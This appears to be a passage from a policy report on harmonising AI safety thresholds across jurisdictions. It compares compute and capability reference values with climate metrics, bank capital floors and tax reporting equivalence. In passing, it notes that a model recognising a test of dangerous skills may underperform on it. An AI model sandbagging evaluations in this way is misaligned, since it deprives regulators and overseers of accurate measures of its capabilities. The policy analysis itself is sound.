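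The list of diseases suggests a better compromise. An AI agreement could name a few events that developers must always report, whatever the harm, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's computers or someone stealing a frontier model's weights. General questions would cover events that nobody thought to list. Officials would still disagree about some of those, and many reports would turn out to be unimportant, but a regulator could read an unnecessary report in a few hours. Having to report to several regulators would be a greater burden on developers, unless one report could meet all their requirements.

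Definitions also cannot make a state report an event it would rather keep quiet. Officials in the survey were, if anything, too ready to notify, but a WHO audit from the same period found that their offices were not yet a major source of early information. Haustein and colleagues suspected that poor surveillance, slow communication within governments, and politics were to blame. In a later survey, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 13% of respondents had never notified WHO of a possible emergency. Of those who had, 76% relied mostly or completely on Annex 2. Only 5% of respondents admitted deciding against notifying. Their reasons included an outbreak with no risk of spreading abroad, infected people who had already gone home, and "maybe fear of its impact".

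## Reference values and how they are kept current

Officials who share a definition can still disagree about how it applies to each case. When a treaty requires quantities instead of descriptions, the parties can reduce that disagreement by agreeing on reference values. Climate reporting depends on these values. A country can add its methane emissions to its carbon dioxide emissions only if it knows how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a tonne of methane is equivalent to.

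Setting a reference value involves three choices. The first is who sets it, which could be the parties, a scientific panel or an agency. The second is whether the treaty states the number or names a source for it, either a dated edition or the latest one. The third is how the number can be changed. The drafters of the Warsaw Convention named gold as their source but provided no quick way to replace it.

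### What a tonne of methane is worth

The *global warming potential* (GWP) of a gas is the heating effect of one tonne of it over a set period, divided by the effect of one tonne of carbon dioxide over the same period. *Common metrics*, a history on the website of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), compares GWPs to exchange rates. A country multiplies its emissions of each gas by the gas's GWP and adds up the results to get a total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

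The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, calculates the values and revises them as the science improves. A 1992 table, reproduced in a United Nations negotiating paper, gives methane a value of 11 over 100 years, leaving out indirect effects that scientists knew would raise it. Later IPCC assessments put the value at 21 in 1995, 25 in 2007 and 28 in 2013. One million tonnes of methane therefore counts as 21, 25 or 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, depending on which report a country uses.

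Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 4 million tonnes of methane a year. Its total in carbon dioxide equivalent is 184 million tonnes if methane's global warming potential is set at 21, 200 million at 25 and 212 million at 28. Under a treaty cap of 190 million tonnes, the country would comply only at the value of 21. The value also affects progress towards percentage targets. If the country cut its methane emissions by a quarter and changed nothing else, its total would fall by 11.4% at a value of 21 and by 13.2% at 28.

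For this reason, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emissions targets for developed countries, fixed the values for each round of targets. Under Article 5(3), a revised value applies only to targets adopted after the revision. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?* compares any other rule to moving the net after someone has kicked the ball. The parties used 21 for the first round of targets and, under a 2011 decision, 25 for the second.

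Annual reporting under the UNFCCC followed a separate timetable, and for about a decade developed and developing countries used different values. In 2002 the parties told both groups to use the 1995 values. In 2013 they decided that developed countries would use the 2007 values from 2015 "until a further decision", but left the instruction to developing countries unchanged. Under these rules, a million tonnes of methane counted as 25 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent in a developed country's report and 21 million in a developing country's.

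The Paris Agreement's reporting rules require all parties in both groups to use the same 100-year values, taken from the IPCC's 2013 report or from a later report if the parties agree on one. The parties later specified the exact table and excluded its separate value of 30 for methane from fossil sources. In 2022 they extended the same values to all reporting under the UNFCCC, with a deadline of 31 December 2024.

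The Paris rule in the UNFCCC (2022) text covers later IPCC values only if they are "agreed upon" by the parties, so new values do not apply automatically. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute instead describes the rule as an agreement to update the values as the IPCC releases them. The IPCC published new values in 2021, but the parties have not adopted them. They have promised to consider an update by 2028.

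### Whether 100 years is the right period

A tonne of methane traps far more heat than a tonne of carbon dioxide but lasts only about 12 years in the air, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. The choice of period therefore affects methane's value more than any of the IPCC's revisions. In the 2013 table, a tonne of methane counts as 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years and 28 over 100. The table also gives the *global temperature potential*, which compares how much warmer each gas leaves the planet at the end of the period. By that measure, a tonne of methane counts as 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years.

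The UNFCCC's scientific advisory body acknowledged in 2011 that 100-year values have limitations for short-lived gases and that GWPs "were not designed with a particular policy goal in mind". A government that wants to slow warming over the next two decades has reason to prefer 84, while one concerned with the temperature in 2125 might choose 4.

A newer proposal, GWP*, combines the level of emissions with changes in that level, according to a 2023 UNFCCC workshop report. In a common version, a country's figure is about 128 times its methane emissions this year minus 120 times its emissions 20 years ago. A country that has emitted a steady million tonnes a year gets a figure of 8 million tonnes. One that emitted none 20 years ago and emits a million tonnes now gets 128 million. One that has cut its emissions from a million tonnes to 900,000 over the 20 years gets about minus 5 million.

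Supporters of GWP* argue that these figures follow the temperature better, because steady methane emissions add little further warming once the gas breaks down about as fast as it is emitted. Critics object that the method is unfair. A poor country that has just built up its cattle herds would get a figure sixteen times as high as that of a rich country with the same emissions, because the rich country started earlier. The two sides disagree about what the figure is for, so better physics cannot settle the dispute.

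The parties dealt with the dispute by requiring one metric and allowing others alongside it. Under UNFCCC's *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence* (2022), a country may add totals that use another metric if it states the values used and the IPCC report they came from. Countries also report the tonnes of each gas, so anyone who disagrees with 28 can recalculate the total with another value. Reporting tonnes matters more than the choice of 28, because it keeps the original measurements usable when the reference value changes.

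### When national law copies the number

A treaty body can change its reference value while national law keeps the old one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes its own table of global warming potentials (GWPs) in the rule that requires large facilities to report emissions. EPA's *What are the global warming potentials (GWPs)* explains that most of the values came from the 2007 IPCC report, and some came from the 2013 report, for gases the earlier one had left out. The EPA changed methane's value to 28 in a rule that took effect in January 2025.

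Many facilities had to report if they emitted at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. When the table counted a tonne of methane as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a site that leaked 950 tonnes of methane and emitted nothing else was exempt, at 23,750 tonnes. With a value of 28, the same site is above the threshold, at 26,600 tonnes. The copied value therefore affected which facilities had to report as well as the amounts they reported.

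Governments also copy values from one treaty to another. When they added hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants, to the ozone treaty in 2016, they listed the IPCC's 2007 global warming potentials in an annex. The annex gives the common refrigerant HFC-134a a value of 1,430, while the table for Paris reporting gives 1,300. A country that uses 1,000 tonnes of it and eventually lets it all escape counts 1.43 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent under the ozone treaty and 1.3 million under the Paris Agreement.

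National law could instead refer to whatever values the parties use at the time, much as Hastings suggested for the gold franc. The legislature would then be accepting values before they are set, which some constitutions restrict.

### Three procedures for changing a number

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances has the strongest updating procedure. Under Article 2(9), the parties can adjust the ozone-depleting potentials in its annexes and speed up the phase-out of any substance already listed. They must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others present. Six months after the official notice, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it.

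The original Montreal Protocol only halved the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals in many spray cans and refrigerators. Parties later used adjustments to require a full phase-out, first by 2000 and then, for developed countries, by 1996. Adjustments bind every party without ratification, so no government can veto a faster schedule for substances already listed. Adding a new substance requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that accept it.

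The 1999 Montreal Convention on air transport updates its liability limits by *tacit acceptance*, in which a change takes effect by a set date unless enough parties object. Under Article 24, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, checks the limits against inflation every five years. If prices have risen by more than 10% since the last revision, ICAO notifies the parties of new limits. According to an ICAO letter, these take effect after six months unless a majority of the parties register disapproval within the first three.

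The cargo limit rose from 17 SDR per kilogram to 19 in 2009, 22 in 2019 and 26 in December 2024. ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) lists the last two increases. Augusta Abogados' *Revision of the limits of liability under the Montreal Convention 1999* gives the 2024 inflation factor as 17.9%, and 22 × 1.179 is 25.9, which rounds to 26. Because the new limit is calculated this way, the 140 parties have little to argue about. Government inaction now helps a change take effect, whereas under the older rules it delayed the switch to SDR.

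The new limits still have to be adopted in national law. ICAO can only invite states to give effect to them, and Clyde & Co's *Montreal Convention Liability Limits* (2024) reports that it asked states to amend their domestic laws. A court bound by a statute that still sets the limit at 22 SDR per kilogram would award 400 SDR too little for a lost 100-kilogram shipment. Paperwork also takes time to catch up, and FIATA's *Air Freight Alert* (2025), a notice from the freight forwarders' federation, mentions a six-month grace period for airlines to manage their stocks of waybills.

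The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold through a procedure that resembles tacit acceptance, but within a single party. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technological developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make an amendment necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time). This procedure is quick, but a new figure would not bind California or South Korea.

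| Value | Who sets it | Where the number is | How it changes | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming potentials for Paris reporting | The IPCC calculates; the parties choose the edition | A named table in the 2013 IPCC report | A new decision of the parties, with a review due by 2028 | All parties |
| Ozone-depleting potentials and phase-out schedules | The parties | Printed in the protocol | Consensus or a qualified vote, then six months' notice | All parties |
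| Air cargo limit | ICAO, by an inflation formula | Printed in the convention, then in ICAO's notices | Six months' notice, unless a majority objects | All parties |
| EU compute threshold | EU legislators, then the Commission | Printed in the AI Act | Delegated act, unless Parliament or Council objects | Companies subject to EU law |

### What a compute threshold should keep up with

The inflation review works because the parties agreed that the limits should keep their purchasing power. There is no similar agreement on what a compute threshold should keep constant, and the two obvious answers would move the threshold in opposite directions.

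One way to keep a compute threshold current is to hold the level of capability it captures constant, which means lowering it as algorithms improve. The other is to keep it near the size of the largest training runs, which means raising it as they grow each year. Heim and Koessler list several further reasons to raise it: regulators may find that models just above the threshold are harmless, cheaper compute brings in smaller companies that can less easily afford to comply, and society may get better at coping with misuse.

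A threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability and one that tracks the largest training runs can diverge quickly. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the compute used in the largest runs quadruples. After two years, a capability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take a ninth of that, or 1.1 × 10²⁴. A threshold that kept its position relative to the largest runs would have risen sixteenfold, to 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is 144 times the capability-based figure. A threshold left at 10²⁵ would miss some models as capable as those it was meant to catch and include more and more that are no longer near the frontier.

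Erben and colleagues favour a threshold that tracks the frontier. They argue that lowering the threshold would bring in large numbers of older models, and some projections already had hundreds of models passing 10²⁵ by 2026. They compare three ways to adjust it. The Commission could tie the threshold to the largest known run, for example at a tenth of it. It could review the figure once or twice a year, allowing for growth between reviews (about twofold over six months). Or it could have a permanent expert body assess the figure continuously, which they tentatively prefer.

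All three methods let developers influence the result through what they disclose. If the largest known run is 5 × 10²⁶, a threshold set at a tenth of it is 5 × 10²⁵. A company that did not disclose a run of 2 × 10²⁷ would keep the threshold at a quarter of its proper level, which would burden its smaller competitors. Continuous assessment by one party also makes harmonisation harder. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10²⁶, the EU would match the American states. If it then went to 1.6 × 10²⁶, the thresholds would differ again, even if its reasoning about the frontier was sound.

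### A floor based on expected harm

The simplest reference value for AI would be the standard chip output suggested earlier for the imaginary treaty. A named body would publish a table listing each chip's peak speed and a default utilisation. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training between 20% and 60%. With a default of 40%, a developer that achieved 60% would under-report its compute by a third, and one that achieved 20% would report double its true total. The table would also need separate entries for each number format, because chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The table would make compute totals easier to compare, but it would not make them a better guide to danger.

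In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to build a common measure of danger itself. They start from the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which describe dangerous capabilities in different words and often rely on private tests. They use "harmonisation" to mean a common minimum and a shared procedure for measuring it, with each company free to be stricter.

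For misuse, they measure expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. Their baseline for stealing passwords with deceptive messages is 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success, which gives $80 billion a year. If AI raised the attempts to 88 million and the success rate to 11%, the harm would be $96.8 billion, so AI would account for $16.8 billion of it. They add up this extra harm for all types of attack and multiply the sum by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

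Anterola and colleagues estimate that open access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would cause about $67.9 billion of extra cyber harm a year. Reducing that to $1 billion would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its open-access level. They acknowledge that these figures are rough. They chose most of the inputs themselves, left out the benefit of AI to defenders, and used an estimate of existing cybercrime that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They take the $1 billion figure from the American state laws, where it refers to a single incident, not a year's total.

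Their proposed cyber floor is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on the dollar figures. A developer must apply stronger safeguards once its model completes the whole attack at least some of the time, with a budget of 100 million tokens and a fixed set of software tools. Fixing the budget matters because models keep getting further as they use more tokens. In the results that Anterola and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.6 completed the attack in none of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 in two and Mythos Preview in six. The common floor would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. OpenAI applied its cyber safeguards to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's stronger result triggered nothing under it.

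The statistical part of the rule fails to stop one lucky attempt from deciding the result, which is its purpose. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero, but it is above zero whenever there is even one success. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, which triggers the floor. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of triggering the floor in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Parties would therefore have to fix the number of attempts in the counting rule, or a developer could avoid the floor by testing less.

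Anterola and colleagues give no floor for biological weapons, because they found no test that covers a whole attack, has been validated by outsiders and still leaves models much room to improve. Sophisticated biological attacks have also been too rare to check estimates against. Their risk model multiplies the chances of success at six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. AI helps most with information, and models already score near the maximum on planning tests, but a lack of physical access and hands-on skill still holds attackers back at other stages. They therefore specify only how a future floor would work. It would apply when experts estimated that an AI model had raised the overall chance of success by a set factor, perhaps two, mainly by helping at the stages that now hold attackers back. They were right not to invent a number, because a treaty would give it more authority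 than the evidence supports.

### A test for the speed of progress

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that is met when a company's models improve at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. They chose these figures to reconcile company policies. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", which Anterola and colleagues take to mean three. Anthropic's is two years of progress in one. Both amount to twelve months of progress beyond the trend, either four extra months in each of three months or one extra month in each of twelve.

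The measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer rate is 2.66 times the earlier one, well short of five times.

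Equal extra progress does not make the two thresholds equivalent, though. A company that improved at twice the old rate for ten years would pass Anthropic's threshold after the first year but never reach a ratio of five. The present case is similar. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. The range of that estimate, 1.3 to 3, is entirely below five.

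Adding up the extra progress would work better. The old trend would have produced 6 points in 134 days, and Anthropic gained 16. The extra 10 points equal about seven months of progress at the old rate. If the company had kept that pace, it would have accumulated a full extra year of progress within about seven months of the start, and a cumulative test would have detected it.

The result also depends on which tests go into the index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. An index with more weight on those subjects would give a higher ratio for the same models.

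### Time horizons

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes skilled people. For METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers timed experts on a range of software and reasoning tasks and found that these times strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. They also found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

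A model's time horizon in hours depends on the tasks used to measure it, which makes it a weaker basis for a treaty than it looks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured some models. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. GPT-5 would have crossed a three-hour legal threshold without any change to the model. METR considered the new set an improvement, and most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but those margins are wide. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

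The range is widest for the best models because few tasks are too hard for them. These are also the models most relevant to a treaty. Anterola and colleagues rejected time horizons for this reason in May 2026. METR has since added much longer tasks, but timing people on such work is slow and expensive. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

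Time horizons also appear shorter on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than forecasts based on METR's chart. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That suggests a horizon of about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours METR reported for the best public models. The tasks and methods differ, so both figures could be right. METR itself found weaknesses outside verifiable tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design evaluations and judged none of the results useful.

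### The argument for a shared value

The argument for a shared AI reference value is that countries measure differently and so need a common figure to compare results. A partial alternative, modelled on climate reporting, is to exchange the underlying measurements and let each government calculate its own totals. That would be enough for sharing information, but not where a treaty attaches a duty to a total, because someone must then decide which total counts.

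A second premise is that some measurable quantity tracks the danger closely enough. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that AI has no scale with equal units of improvement, comparable to degrees of temperature. A ten-point rise might be trivial at one end of a test and enormous at the other. A flawed metric can still be useful for decades, as the 100-year GWP has been. But methane does not respond to how people measure it, whereas developers can train a model to do well on a chosen test, and a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills may underperform on it.

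The parties would also need a body they all trust to do the measuring. The IPCC works mostly from published research that any government can check. METR needed Anthropic's permission to see inside the company, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other governments could not have checked the estimate of a twofold speed-up. OpenAI wants the law to make companies publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up AI research, which would help. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI has also proposed pacing development by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Companies could compare their scores only if they used the same text and divided it into tokens the same way.

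Next, the parties must be able to update the value before it becomes outdated. Methane's value rose by only a third between 1995 and 2013, so the climate process's slow updates did little damage. If AI time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow about threefold during the six months' notice that both Montreal treaties require, and about 100,000-fold between five-yearly reviews. The parties could let a threshold rise automatically along the trend, as ICAO's limits follow prices, but the trend is unstable. Over two years, time horizons would grow elevenfold if they doubled every seven months, but a hundredfold if they doubled every 3.6 months.

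Finally, governments would have to accept changes they had not individually approved. They do so for air cargo because the changes follow a neutral inflation formula, and for ozone because they had already agreed on which chemicals to control. Updating an AI capability measure means choosing new tasks. Each choice could push one country's companies over a threshold and leave another's below it, so governments are unlikely to accept these updates simply by not objecting.

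A conversion table for chips meets all five premises reasonably well, since manufacturers publish peak speeds and anyone can check the arithmetic. A capability score with legal duties attached fails at least three of them. It could still be reported as a supplement, as other climate metrics are, provided the developer names the test version. Another government can interpret a figure such as "3 hours 34 minutes on METR's January 2026 tasks", and can measure it again when the tasks change.

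## Floors, equivalence and the case for letting rules differ

Reference values help states that want to measure the same thing. States that would rather keep their own metrics and thresholds can still limit how far their rules diverge, or accept compliance with each other's rules in place of compliance with their own. Banking regulators and tax authorities have tried both for years. Their experience is also relevant to whether differences between AI thresholds matter.

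### Four arrangements

Suppose a developer based in state A offers its models in A, B and C. Each state sets its own threshold, so A requires a report above 10²⁶ operations, B above 10²⁵ and C above 3 × 10²⁵.

Under a *uniform rule*, a treaty sets one threshold and one counting rule, and no state may be stricter or laxer. A *floor* requires every state to be at least as strict as a common minimum. A lower compute threshold is stricter because it covers more models, so this floor would be a maximum, such as "no threshold above 10²⁶". All three states could then keep their present laws.

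*Equivalence* leaves the laws different but spares the developer from complying with some of them. B examines A's law, decides that it serves the same purpose well enough, and accepts compliance with it in place of its own. B can do this without A doing the same in return, and can withdraw its acceptance later. Under *mutual recognition*, the states promise one another in advance to accept whatever satisfies the developer's home state. The EU has applied this principle to most goods since 1979, when its Court of Justice ruled on Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. The court held that West Germany could not use its 25% minimum alcohol content for fruit liqueurs to keep out a weaker one lawfully made and sold in France.

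| Arrangement | What the states agree | Model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | All use 10²⁵ and one counting rule | Same report to A, B and C | Same report to A, B and C |
| Floor | No threshold above 10²⁶ | Separate reports in B and C, none in A | Three reports, each under local rules |
| Equivalence | B accepts compliance with A's law, C does not | Report in C, none in A; B must decide whether that is enough | One report satisfies A and B; separate report in C |
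| Mutual recognition | All accept compliance with the law of the developer's home state | No report anywhere | One report, in A |

Equivalence and mutual recognition both reduce paperwork for the larger model, and the governments lose little as long as A passes on the information it receives. For the smaller model, mutual recognition overrides the thresholds that B and C chose, and equivalence may override B's.

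### A floor under bank capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners lose before its depositors lose anything. Regulators require capital to be at least a set share of the bank's *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators from 27 jurisdictions, agrees on the minimum share. Its standards are not legally binding, but members put them into national law and may require more capital than the minimum.

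That gives banks a common threshold, but large banks do much of the calculation themselves. With their regulator's approval, they can use internal models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. Under the more advanced approach, they also estimate how much of the loan they would lose (CEPS, 2026). A bank whose models make its loans look safer gets a smaller total, and so a higher capital ratio with the same capital.

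The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes a test of how much the models differ. The Committee gave 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of borrowers: 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers it was exposed to, so that it would report figures it used in practice. For most of the list, the banks assumed the same type of loan, so any differences came mainly from the banks' methods or their regulators' rules.

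The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss after a default was 25 to 35 percentage points wide. To measure the effect on capital ratios, the Committee assumed that every bank reported 10%, then recalculated each ratio using the median risk weights. For example, a bank with capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100 would see its ratio fall to 8% if the median weights raised those assets to 125. For 22 of the 32 banks, the result stayed within one point of 10%. The ratios of the most extreme banks moved up or down by about 1.5 to 2 points, so two banks that both reported 10% could be more than three points apart under the same risk weights.

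These results are rough because large, safe borrowers rarely default, which left the banks with little data, and because the companies on the list made up less than a tenth of the average participant's corporate lending. The Committee also warned that an outlier was not necessarily wrong. In a separate analysis of more than 100 banks, it found that up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights reflected real differences in what the banks lent and to whom. Two kinds of national choice that it could quantify, older capital floors and partial use of standard weights, explained only about 3% and 5% of the variation, so identical national laws would probably have left much of the problem in place.

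### The output floor

In 2017 the Committee added an *output floor*. The *Statement from the Superintendent of Financial Institutions*, from Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, defines this as a minimum for the risk-weighted assets that a bank's models produce, set as a percentage of what the standardised method gives. The floor is normally 72.5%, according to OSFI's *Modification to the Capital Floor Transition schedule*, which lists the floor's aims as less variability and easier comparison.

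Suppose two banks hold identical loans, with risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standardised method, and each has €8 billion of capital. One bank's own model puts its risk-weighted assets at €50 billion and the other's at €80 billion, so they report capital ratios of 16% and 10%. The output floor requires the first bank to use €72.5 billion, which lowers its ratio to 11% and narrows the gap between the banks from six percentage points to one. The Committee also stopped banks from using their own models for shares, and from using the advanced method for loans to other banks and to companies with annual revenue above €500 million, as CEPS notes.

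By the end of September 2025, the output floor was in effect in about 80% of member jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee. Its level and timetable vary among them. The Committee's schedule called for the floor to be fully phased in by 2028, but the EU will not apply it in full until 2032, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will start applying them on 1 January 2027, two years later than it first planned, according to Eurofi (2026). Canada has frozen its floor at 67.5% until further notice and has promised banks two years' warning before any increase. In the example above, a Canadian bank could report 11.9%, compared with 11% under the full floor.

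The American rules are harder to compare. The largest US banks currently calculate their ratios by both the standardised method and their own models, and must meet the stricter result. This amounts to an output floor of 100% of the American standardised figure. In March 2026 US regulators proposed a single calculation without the model-based approach, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. The law firm reports an estimated cut of up to 4.8% in the core capital the largest banks must hold. The regulators also plan to leave out the output floor for banks' trading businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026). The Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its rules on 1 December (EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).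 A country that doesn't use models for ordinary loans needs no output floor for them, so the lack of one does not show that the American rules are laxer. To find out whether they are, another regulator would have to apply both sets of rules to the same loans.

An AI treaty with a floor of 10²⁶ operations and no counting rule would resemble bank capital rules before 2017. The treaty could borrow the output floor by requiring developers to report at least, say, 72.5% of the figure given by the usual six-operations formula. If the formula gave 1.5 × 10²⁶ and a developer's own estimate was 9 × 10²⁵, the developer would have to report 1.09 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. This would work only for models that fit the formula, and the percentage would need its own justification.

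### Equivalence and the €750 million threshold

Tax authorities have used a form of equivalence for about a decade. Large multinational groups must report their revenue, profits, taxes and staff in each country where they operate. The parent company normally files one report in its home country, and the tax authority there shares it with the others. The OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024) sets the threshold at annual group revenue of €750 million, or a "near equivalent" in domestic currency as of January 2015. The OECD originally expected this threshold to exempt 85% to 90% of multinational groups.

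Countries do not have to update their thresholds when exchange rates move, so the thresholds drift apart. The OECD deals with this by telling other countries not to demand a local report from a group that complies with its home threshold, provided that threshold was a near equivalent in January 2015.

*Country-by-Country reporting*, from the manual of the British tax authority, HMRC, gives the example of a country with a threshold of $850 million, which implies a rate of about $1.13 to the euro. A group based there with revenue of $840 million does not have to file at home. If the euro has since fallen to $1.05, the group's revenue is now €800 million, which is above the British threshold, and the wording of the regulations would require its British subsidiary to file. HMRC does not require it to, because only the exchange rate put the group over the threshold.

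The rule prevents unexpected filing requirements, but groups of the same size can still be treated differently. A French group with the same €800 million must report. If the euro instead rose to $1.20, the home threshold would be worth €708 million, and a group with $870 million, or €725 million, would have to file while a French group of the same size would not. Governments have accepted these differences near the threshold in return for a stable rule.

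The rule also depends on each country applying it. *Switzerland* (Stocker and Belet, 2017) describes a Swiss group with revenue of 850 million francs. Switzerland had set its threshold at 900 million, using the exchange rate on 1 January 2015. Australia's threshold was A$1 billion, which it converted at the average rate for the reporting year, giving about 762 million francs for 2016. The group was therefore exempt at home but had to report in Australia. Part of the problem was that the reference value was tied to "January 2015" rather than a specific day, and the Swiss central bank stopped holding down the franc in the middle of that month. At the late-January rate of roughly 1.05 francs to the euro, the Swiss threshold would have been under 800 million, and the group would have had to file at home.

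Equivalence is weaker still when countries apply the same threshold differently. Suppose a group changes its accounting year and has a six-month period with revenue of €500 million. Its home country may use the actual figure, which is below the €750 million threshold. Another country may scale the revenue up to €1 billion for a full year, or halve the threshold to €375 million, and the group would have to report under either method. The OECD allows all three methods. It recognises that the group could then face local filing abroad, and encourages but does not require the home country to accept a voluntary report.

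Equivalence in tax reporting depends on two conditions that AI laws do not meet. First, the national tax thresholds began as the same number, so most differences between them are small. By contrast, the EU's compute threshold for AI is a tenth of California's. Second, tax authorities receive one another's reports. In February 2025, the OECD counted around 120 jurisdictions with reporting laws and more than 4,450 exchange relationships. If the exchange with a group's home country fails, HMRC can require the British subsidiary to file locally. An AI regulator that accepted foreign compliance without such a fallback might never receive the information.

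### Equivalence clauses in AI law

California's SB 53 contains an equivalence clause, but only for incident reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. Complying with that rule then counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section, and breaking it counts as violating that section. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions.

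The developer would still have to publish its safety framework and model reports under state law. The federal rule need not require developers to send incident reports to California, so the state could accept the rule as equivalent and stop receiving the reports. The clause also does not cover foreign law, so a developer that has sent the EU's AI Office a detailed analysis of an incident must still report the incident to California if it meets the state's definition.

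The EU's AI Act comes closest to mutual recognition in its rules for high-risk systems. Testing bodies in another country can certify these systems for the EU market if the EU has an agreement with that country. The Act has no similar clause for general-purpose models, so complying with SB 53 does not count towards a provider's duties under the Act.

California had no federal statute to designate in December 2026, because Congress had not passed one for frontier AI. A federal bill could override state laws, creating a uniform rule within the United States, or set a floor and leave stricter state laws in force. SB 53's designation clause would matter mainly in the second case, by sparing developers a duplicate report. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have limited state regulation without putting a federal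 standard in its place.

*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all prefer a single US-led body to a patchwork of state laws or rival national rules. They disagree about its powers, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a release. One set of rules would save these companies money, but that does not make the proposal wrong.

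### Do rules drift towards the laxest?

The usual argument for a common threshold has four premises:

1. A stricter rule costs developers enough to affect their decisions.
2. Developers can avoid it by moving their work to a laxer state.
3. Governments loosen or delay their own rules to match laxer ones.
4. Laxer rules make serious accidents or misuse more likely.

If all four hold, different thresholds weaken safety even in states that started out strict.

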